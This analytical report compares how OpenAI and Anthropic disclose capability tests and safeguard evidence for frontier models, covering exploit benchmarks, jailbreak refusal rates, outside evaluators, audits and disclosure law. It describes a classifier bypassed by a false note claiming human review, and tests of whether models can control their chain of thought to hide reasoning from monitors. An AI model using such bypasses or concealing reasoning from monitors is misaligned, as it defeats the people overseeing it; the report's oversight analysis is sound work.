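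OpenAI measured Astra's ability to write exploits partly with ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description and ordinary debugging tools, but no example of a working attack. The benchmark divides an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves full code execution, the model scores 16 out of 16 for that flaw. Otherwise, it gets a point for each different step it completed.

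Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI explains the scoring, so a reader can work out that this doesn't mean Astra succeeds on every attempt. A model with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts at a flaw 99% of the time, and would score 100% across all 41 flaws about two times in three.

OpenAI built a second set of 20 flaws in case the older ones were in Astra's training data. Astra scored 31.5% on this set, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol scored 5.5%.

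The two figures probably use different scoring, so the drop from 100% is weaker evidence than it looks that the first score was inflated. 31.5% of 20 flaws is 6.3, which isn't a whole number, so OpenAI presumably averaged over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 31.5% chance of solving each flaw on every attempt, it would solve about 85% of them at least once in five tries. The scoring could therefore account for much of the drop, though less if Astra's successes came from a few easy flaws.

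The matching safeguard claim is that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. When OpenAI announced this figure on September 1, it said little about the test and did not say whether its classifiers were running. The full system card, however, lists the same score among results for fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, which OpenAI ran on the model without its production safeguards.

The card also gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, which suggests a set of roughly 350 prompts. Half of the published score comes from attackers that OpenAI had used in training and half from one that it had not, so the refusal rate against the unfamiliar attacker could be well below the published score. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it refused 83% of the others.

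Cybersecurity is the only area in which OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, yet Astra's cybersecurity score is the lowest of its five on these fixed sets. The other four, for biology and violence, range from 94.7% to 98.3%. OpenAI did not publish a minimum score for any of the five.

OpenAI also tested the complete system. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. These results are more relevant to the verdict than the 91.5% because the safeguards were on. But OpenAI reports only the computing time for part of this red-teaming, not the number of attempts. Its most precise figure for resistance to cyber jailbreaks is therefore for the model alone, not the complete system that customers use.

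### Six questions about twelve claims

The table extends this comparison to more of the two cards. For each model, it lists three claims about abilities, each followed by a claim about a safeguard against that ability's misuse. The scores are this report's own judgements, not published ratings, and another reader could reasonably score some claims differently.

The questions are whether the developer reported a numerical result, described the test set, set a pass mark beforehand, and tested the deployed setup; who ran the test; and whether another organization could repeat it, given suitable access to the model. The deployed setup is the released model with its normal safeguards. "Partly" in that column means the safeguards were on but the testers used an earlier version or a special interface.

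| Claim | Number | Test set described | Pass mark | Deployed setup | Tester | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra writes exploits (ExploitBench) | Yes | Yes | No | No | OpenAI | Yes |
| Astra refuses cyber jailbreaks | Yes | Partly | No | No | OpenAI | No |
| Astra solves virology lab problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | OpenAI | Yes |
| Astra refuses dangerous biology requests | Yes | Partly | No | No | OpenAI | No |
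| Astra attacks real software | Yes | Partly | No | Not stated | Irregular | No |
| Astra withstands hired jailbreakers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Four unnamed companies | No |
| Opus 5 writes exploits (ExploitBench) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Anthropic | Yes |
| Opus 5 withstands an automated cyber attacker | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Anthropic | No |
| Opus 5 solves virology lab problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic | Yes |
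| Opus 5's safeguards block help with known weapons | No | No | No | No | None named | No |
| Opus 5 attacks simulated networks | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated | UK AISI | No |
| Opus 5 withstands hired red-teamers | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Three companies | Partly |

Each pair compares either two in-house tests or two outside tests, so the tester column gives neither side an advantage. On the other five questions, the capability claims get 17 full yes answers out of a possible 30, and the safeguard claims get 5.

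The exact totals depend on which claims are compared. For example, SecureBio's test of Astra's biology refusals has clear percentages and would have scored better than the claim about hired jailbreakers. The row on known weapons also understates Anthropic's reporting, because the evidence for those safeguards is in its Risk Reports. Using the SecureBio test and counting the Risk Reports would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

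The deployed-setup column matters mainly for safeguards, because capability tests are supposed to run with the safeguards off.

The largest difference is that capability tests are easier to repeat than safeguard tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both used virology questions from SecureBio, apparently the same set, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 55.78% in OpenAI's run and 57.8% in SecureBio's, which treated refusals differently. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 59%. Outsiders can therefore compare the two companies' models and check one result against another. But each company mostly uses private prompts and tasks to test resistance to jailbreaks.

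Even results on the same public benchmark may not be comparable. Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, on which Opus 5 scored 70%. Anthropic counted three attempts per flaw, while OpenAI counted five, and it prompted the model to continue whenever the model gave up early. Across all its attempts, with and without this prompting, Opus 5 achieved full code execution 99 times out of 410, or 24%. Anthropic published both figures, so readers can see how much the scoring matters.

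Only the virology tests have a real pass mark. Anthropic considers a score notable if it matches the expert average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. Neither company sets a minimum refusal rate, perhaps partly because refusals have no obvious standard comparable to human performance on ability tests.

### Where capability findings are thin

Detailed capability tests don't always determine whether a developer concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests for novel biological weapons, which involved analysing and designing RNA sequences, Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. It also exceeded the benchmark on a test of predicting which virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not cross its CB-2 threshold.

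The conclusion relied partly on a much smaller experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project with 30 finished designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice and delivered 17 unranked designs on one attempt and nothing on the other. Anthropic argues that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work, a weakness that the narrower tests missed. That is plausible, but three runs are weak evidence for such an important judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale.

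The evidence on AI research is even thinner. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so the company no longer relies on those tasks. The most significant factor in its verdict was that its staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its own research, but publishes little of this "for competitive reasons". Judged on the six questions, this finding would do little better than the reporting on safeguards against known weapons.

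OpenAI's finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity also depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't check. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because publishing them could help attackers before the flaws are fixed. Still, a single working attack is much easier to interpret than a small number of failures.

### Reasons for the difference

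One possible explanation for the gap in detail is that sufficiency is harder to prove than capability. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but safeguards are sufficient only if no practical route to severe harm remains. Testers can never try every route, so any list of failed attacks is incomplete.

This explanation fits the evidence fairly well. Anthropic's findings that Opus 5 had not crossed the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research are also claims that something is absent, and they also depended heavily on judgement. But a developer can still describe an inconclusive test precisely. OpenAI's finding that Astra is not Critical in biology is another claim of absence, and OpenAI describes the tests behind it in detail. In one, the model saw data on 5,000 virus variants and had to predict how well 1,100 others would package, and OpenAI published the warning level. So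 the difficulty of proving a negative doesn't explain why OpenAI omits the number of attempts from its jailbreak results.

Another explanation is that details about safeguards help attackers. As with the government institutes' tests, this justifies withholding the attacks themselves, but not sample sizes, hours of testing or pass marks.

In its capability reporting, OpenAI has published useful results while keeping dangerous details secret. In Sandbox Bench, Astra attacked 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI did not name the software, but it did report that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and broke the results down by type of software. It could report attacks on its safeguards in much the same way.

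Capability testing is also more mature than safeguard testing, which explains more of the difference. Several organizations can work on the same capability test, and some of its mistakes are found. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding software flaws, could not reliably identify the cause of a crash, so it improved the grader and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer. OpenAI also decided to retire a protein test, partly because a setting's name, which included "single_true", had revealed how many correct answers each question had.

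Age only partly explains a test's maturity. Researchers published ExploitBench in 2026, and both companies had adopted it within months. A public jailbreak benchmark could spread just as quickly, but it might soon stop being useful, because a developer could train its model to refuse those specific prompts. This makes it harder to create repeatable safeguard tests. An outside organization could solve this by keeping the prompts private and running them against several companies' products.

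Developers also have a commercial reason to report capabilities in detail, since customers pay for them. The general capabilities chapter of Anthropic's Opus 5 card is more than 40 pages long. In the cybersecurity chapter, about nine pages cover capability tests and about six cover safeguards. The difference is larger in the part on chemical and biological weapons, which has about 12 pages on evaluations and a single paragraph listing the protections for known weapons.

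However, promotion is a poor explanation for how the companies report dangerous abilities. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score might be inflated, and Anthropic stressed that Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. Companies that wanted only to impress customers would have little reason to do either.

It explains the choice of headlines better. OpenAI's announcement featured the large rise in cyber refusals. The results of a separate set of cyber safety tests, which score responses from 0 to 1, are more mixed:

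| Source of the requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Synthetic agent tasks | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Agent tasks adapted from real use | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on two of the three, though OpenAI considers the tasks adapted from real use much more realistic than the synthetic ones. A reader of the announcement would not have expected any decline. The card is better in this respect because readers can check the claim of improvement against several tests.

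The best explanation for the lack of pass marks and shared tests seems to be that safeguard testing is still immature, and the need for secrecy justifies withholding the attacks themselves. Neither explains why developers leave out basic facts, such as the number of attempts, that they could publish with little downside.

### Safeguards that developers report well

Some safeguard reporting is as detailed as capability reporting. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report contained an explicit argument, results from several tests and an account of their limits. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains its automated cyber attacker step by step, including its 400-call limit, the types of task and the check for success. Anthropic also names the three outside red-teaming companies and reports how long each worked or how many attempts it made.

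OpenAI's safeguards chapter for Astra covers threat models, refusals, monitors, red-teaming, account enforcement, trusted access and security. It includes an end-to-end test of the misuse monitors on difficult, expert-validated cases. It also gives useful detail on gaps in the monitoring of Astra's own actions. For example, the monitoring does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, and for some requests on another interface it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the task.

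The best reporting on Astra concerns whether the model could evade monitoring. OpenAI used CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks that measures how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. A task might require the model to avoid certain words or to reason in alternating upper- and lower-case letters. If the model can do this easily, it may also be able to hide incriminating reasoning from a monitor.

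OpenAI reports results for chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. UK AISI also found an increase in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

These results are unfavourable to the product, but OpenAI reported them with numbers and a description of the test set, and they have independent support. They are strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI reports safeguards in detail only when the results are good. However, CoT-Control measures an ability of the model, so OpenAI could use the methods of capability testing. It is harder to measure how often a monitor would catch a model that was really trying to hide something.

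### Whether disclosure has grown

Since May 2025, developers have published more about cyber safeguards, while Anthropic has moved much of its evidence on biological safeguards from its system cards to its periodic Risk Reports.

Developers can refer to safeguards described elsewhere instead of repeating the description with every release, but the card itself may then contain little about safeguards. In the summary of its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports four cyber evaluations in more depth and says that the safeguards are similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. That is reasonable for a model less capable than either, but readers have to look elsewhere for evidence that the safeguards work.

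The approach is less satisfactory when a new model is more capable than the last. Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because its cyber abilities had increased, and warned that the classifiers would still block some harmless requests. Readers can learn from this phrase that the margin grew, but not by how much. The card also links to the redacted August Risk Report.

OpenAI's public safeguard reporting has grown since it first treated models as High. It now publishes a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, with the omissions already noted for Astra. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which reuse the GPT-5.6 safeguards, it added new refusal and jailbreak results and again declared the safeguards "sufficient" for public launch.

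The new results show the risk of relying too much on old evidence. GPT-6 Sol's average cyber safety score on real chats was 0.957, compared with 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the regression as modest, but the average shortfall from a perfect score grew about two and a half times. This does not establish that the product became less safe, because the models have other safeguards. However, a new model can behave differently with the same safeguards in place, and readers could not have learned this from a reference to the earlier card.

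Detailed reporting also lets outsiders ask better questions. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of Anthropic's card, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the share of FrontierBench tasks that triggered the safety classifiers had dropped from 42% to 5%, with little change in robustness measures. He thought this was a great trade if Anthropic could accept blocking 99% of harmful requests instead of 100%, and asked why the company couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable.

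## What outsiders can confirm

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "confirm internally and show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". A detailed system card helps show this, but most of its numbers come from tests that only the developer could run. How much an outsider can confirm depends on the claim.

| What a check requires | A real claim | What a check could establish | What would remain uncertain |
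|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether the reports came out on time | Whether they are accurate |
| Ordinary use | Claude Fable 5 restricts many biology questions | Whether it blocks a particular harmless question today | Whether a jailbreak gets past the restriction |
| Testing with permission | Fable 5's cyber classifiers should withstand several days of attack by top experts | Whether one team can break them in that time | Whether a better team could, or whether later versions are as strong |
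| Confidential access | OpenAI has patched the flaws that outsiders found in its internal monitoring | Whether the same attacks still work | Whether the monitoring has other flaws |
| No method exists yet | GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Nothing conclusive | How likely severe harm is |

### Public documents and ordinary use

Outsiders can easily check the claim about Risk Reports. Anthropic announced the first on February 24, 2026, and published the second on August 14, within its six-month limit.

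Specialists can also use public documents to check a developer's reasoning. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But its reviewers could not tell whether an RNA design task had tested the model fairly. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers valued an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They could identify this possible weakness, but only Anthropic could rerun the test with a larger budget.

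The developer also chooses which facts to publish. Zvi Mowshowitz found the August Risk Report moderately reassuring, partly because Anthropic admitted to many mistakes it could have kept quiet about. He added that this assumes Anthropic did not omit the worst ones, which readers of the report can't check.

Users can check some claims about restrictions by using the model. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology queries with both harmless and harmful uses. Any biologist can confirm this by asking the model about routine work. Users can't check another claim in the article, that Anthropic blocked accounts whose work could have supported biological weapons. The company identified about 35 research efforts of potential concern in 30 days of activity, but it could not be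 certain whether the people involved intended harm. Even someone with all of Anthropic's records would therefore struggle to say how many attacks the safeguards had prevented.

For the same reason, no one can directly confirm OpenAI's overall verdict that its safeguards are sufficient. A catastrophe that Astra helped to cause would be strong evidence against that verdict, but a year without one only weakly supports it. If the true risk were 10% a year, which almost everyone would consider far too high, there would still be a 90% chance of a year without a catastrophe.

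### Testing without permission

A researcher who wants to attack the safeguards seriously has to get permission or break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit users from bypassing their protections without authorization. They have good reason to, because a monitor often can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker, but the rule means that researchers can lose their accounts for running the most informative tests.

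A ban also limits what the researcher can conclude. If a developer bans an account after 30 failed jailbreak attempts, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The researcher could open another account, but that would mean evading the ban, as a real attacker would.

Developers can also change their classifiers without telling anyone. If a researcher makes 300 attempts and all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. But if the developer replaced the classifier halfway through, the researcher has only 150 attempts on each version, and the bound for each is 2%. A researcher who doesn't know about the change might publish the 1% figure for a system that no longer exists. If a jailbreak stops working overnight, the researcher can't tell whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that wording.

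Outsiders could confirm much more if developers attached a safeguard version number to each response and published a dated list of changes. Attackers would gain little, since they can already find out whether a jailbreak works by trying it.

### Testing with permission

Authorized testers, including the government institutes, avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers could completely bypass an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. Anthropic has patched that weakness.

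Developers can attach conditions to the access they give outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

METR disclosed this condition, but a right of approval makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, even if the developer rarely withholds approval. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, of which six are favourable. If the developer approves all six and half of the others, six of the eight published reports are favourable, which is 75% rather than the true 60%.

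Even an unrestricted test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Outside reviewers with confidential access can check a developer's argument that its safeguards are sufficient, which they could not do by running jailbreak tests. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no major conflicts of interest. METR began reviewing the reports before Anthropic considered outside review mandatory.

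METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's evidence included five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together, so readers can see how the review changed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which Anthropic was apparently willing to do.

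By November 5, METR had also reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated AI research, neither of which is mainly about safeguards against misuse. METR's most direct findings about safeguards come from a separate exercise in March 2026, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

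The chapter on chemical and biological weapons went to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that had published a pilot review of the previous report. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also demand an outside review but had not done so.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic started first. By October 15, six employees of the evaluator METR had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the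 models.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

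SecureBio's review is the most directly relevant to Anthropic's biological safeguards, but SecureBio has the weakest right to publish. Under its principles, SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings, though a developer that can refuse to approve a review has less need to redact it. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

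The evaluator's independence also matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule is sensible because a critical report could put much more than the evaluation contract at risk.

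OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with four organizations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal.
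- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly good. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

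Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack and can talk only to certain staff, and no evaluator has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The agreements also mostly cover the model's own behaviour, so they leave OpenAI's biological classifiers, account bans and vetting largely unexamined.

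An earlier pilot at OpenAI had stricter publication terms. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

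Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

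### Levels of audit assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of confidence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, has therefore proposed four assurance levels. The lowest level involves audits with limited time and access, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

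Anthropic failed to run its biological classifiers on contractor platforms. An auditor who read only the February Risk Report would have missed the gap, because Anthropic had not considered those platforms. But one with a complete list of the ways people reach the model could have checked each of them by sending a test message that should trigger the classifiers.

Suppose the list has 20 entries and the auditor tests five at random each quarter. Over three quarters, the auditor would have a 58% chance of testing the faulty platform at least once. An auditor who tested all 20 would find the fault in the first quarter, if the list was complete. An audit report should therefore state who supplied the list and how the auditor chose what to test.

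### What the law requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers now also have legal duties, most of which concern disclosure rather than how strong the safeguards must be.

| Rule | What the developer provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model | The public, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
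| EU Code of Practice | A model report justifying the remaining risk | The European Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU AI Act | Documents or model access that the Commission demands | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of safety incidents | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the incident reports |
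| White House accord | Cooperation with an outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor or evaluator |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they review whether their safeguards are adequate before release or extensive internal use, and how they use third parties to assess whether the safeguards work. In their transparency reports, they must summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't set a minimum refusal rate or require a developer to publish its full safeguards report.

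The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. This rule is easiest to enforce against specific claims. If a developer falsely reported that its model refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, its records could prove the figure false. It would be much harder to prove that safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so the law may give companies a small incentive to be vague. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex likewise depended on how to interpret OpenAI's framework.

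The EU Code gives officials much more evidence. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report that describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself, whether or not the developers signed. However, companies don't need the AI Office to approve their safeguards before release, and the Code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

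California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor can examine evidence that the public can't, but the public benefits only if it, or a regulator who can act on the findings, learns the auditor's conclusions and any limits on the auditor's access.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is voluntary. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Those agreements leave out most safeguards against misuse, so a company can apparently claim to honour the accord without any outside check on whether its classifiers work.

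### What should stay secret

Developers have good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and the exact rules their classifiers follow, since attackers could write prompts that evade those rules. Sharing this material with evaluators creates another place it could leak from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to isolated groups within the organization. Attackers still stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

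Much of what developers leave out would be far less useful to an attacker:

| Detail | Help to an attacker | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks and exact classifier rules | High | Withhold |
| Detailed threat models | Possibly high | Show to confidential reviewers and publish a summary |
| Number of attempts and successes | Low | Publish |
| Testers' hours and level of access | Low | Publish |
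| Pass marks and false-alarm rates | Low | Publish, with pass marks set before testing |
| Repair times | Some | Publish past figures after a delay |

Pass marks are the most debatable of the low-risk details, but publishing them would help readers more than attackers. If a developer announced that it accepted one universal jailbreak per 100 hours of expert work, an attacker would know roughly how much effort to plan for. But developers already publish test results measured in hours, and the attacker would still have to find the jailbreak.

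Developers need to be more careful about publishing repair times because an attacker could use them to plan. Someone who knew that fixes usually take ten days could prepare all their questions before using a new jailbreak. A developer could instead publish the median and longest repair times for the previous half-year. Anthropic has already published a rough estimate for classifier adjustments, so it evidently doesn't consider that too dangerous to share.

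The general types of safeguard are also largely public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists them on behalf of the companies that use them.

Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy as reasons for redaction, in addition to protecting the public. Intellectual property is the hardest reason to judge from outside, because a training method could be valuable to a rival and also relevant to whether the model is safe. Reuters reports, citing a person familiar with past dealings, that this overlap has led to disputes between evaluators and developers. Protecting intellectual property is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of hours that a red team worked.

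For its August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal documents, Slack messages and code. According to The Next Web, one criticism in the resulting review was that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but kept the redaction. The review took 24 minutes and was not independent, since the company's own model produced it, but it let readers know that an important incident was missing from the report.

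Readers could judge redactions better if developers explained each one. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published framework or transparency report to describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. In its own assessments, SecureBio also indicates whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. An outside reviewer who has read the full text should make that statement for a developer's safeguards report.
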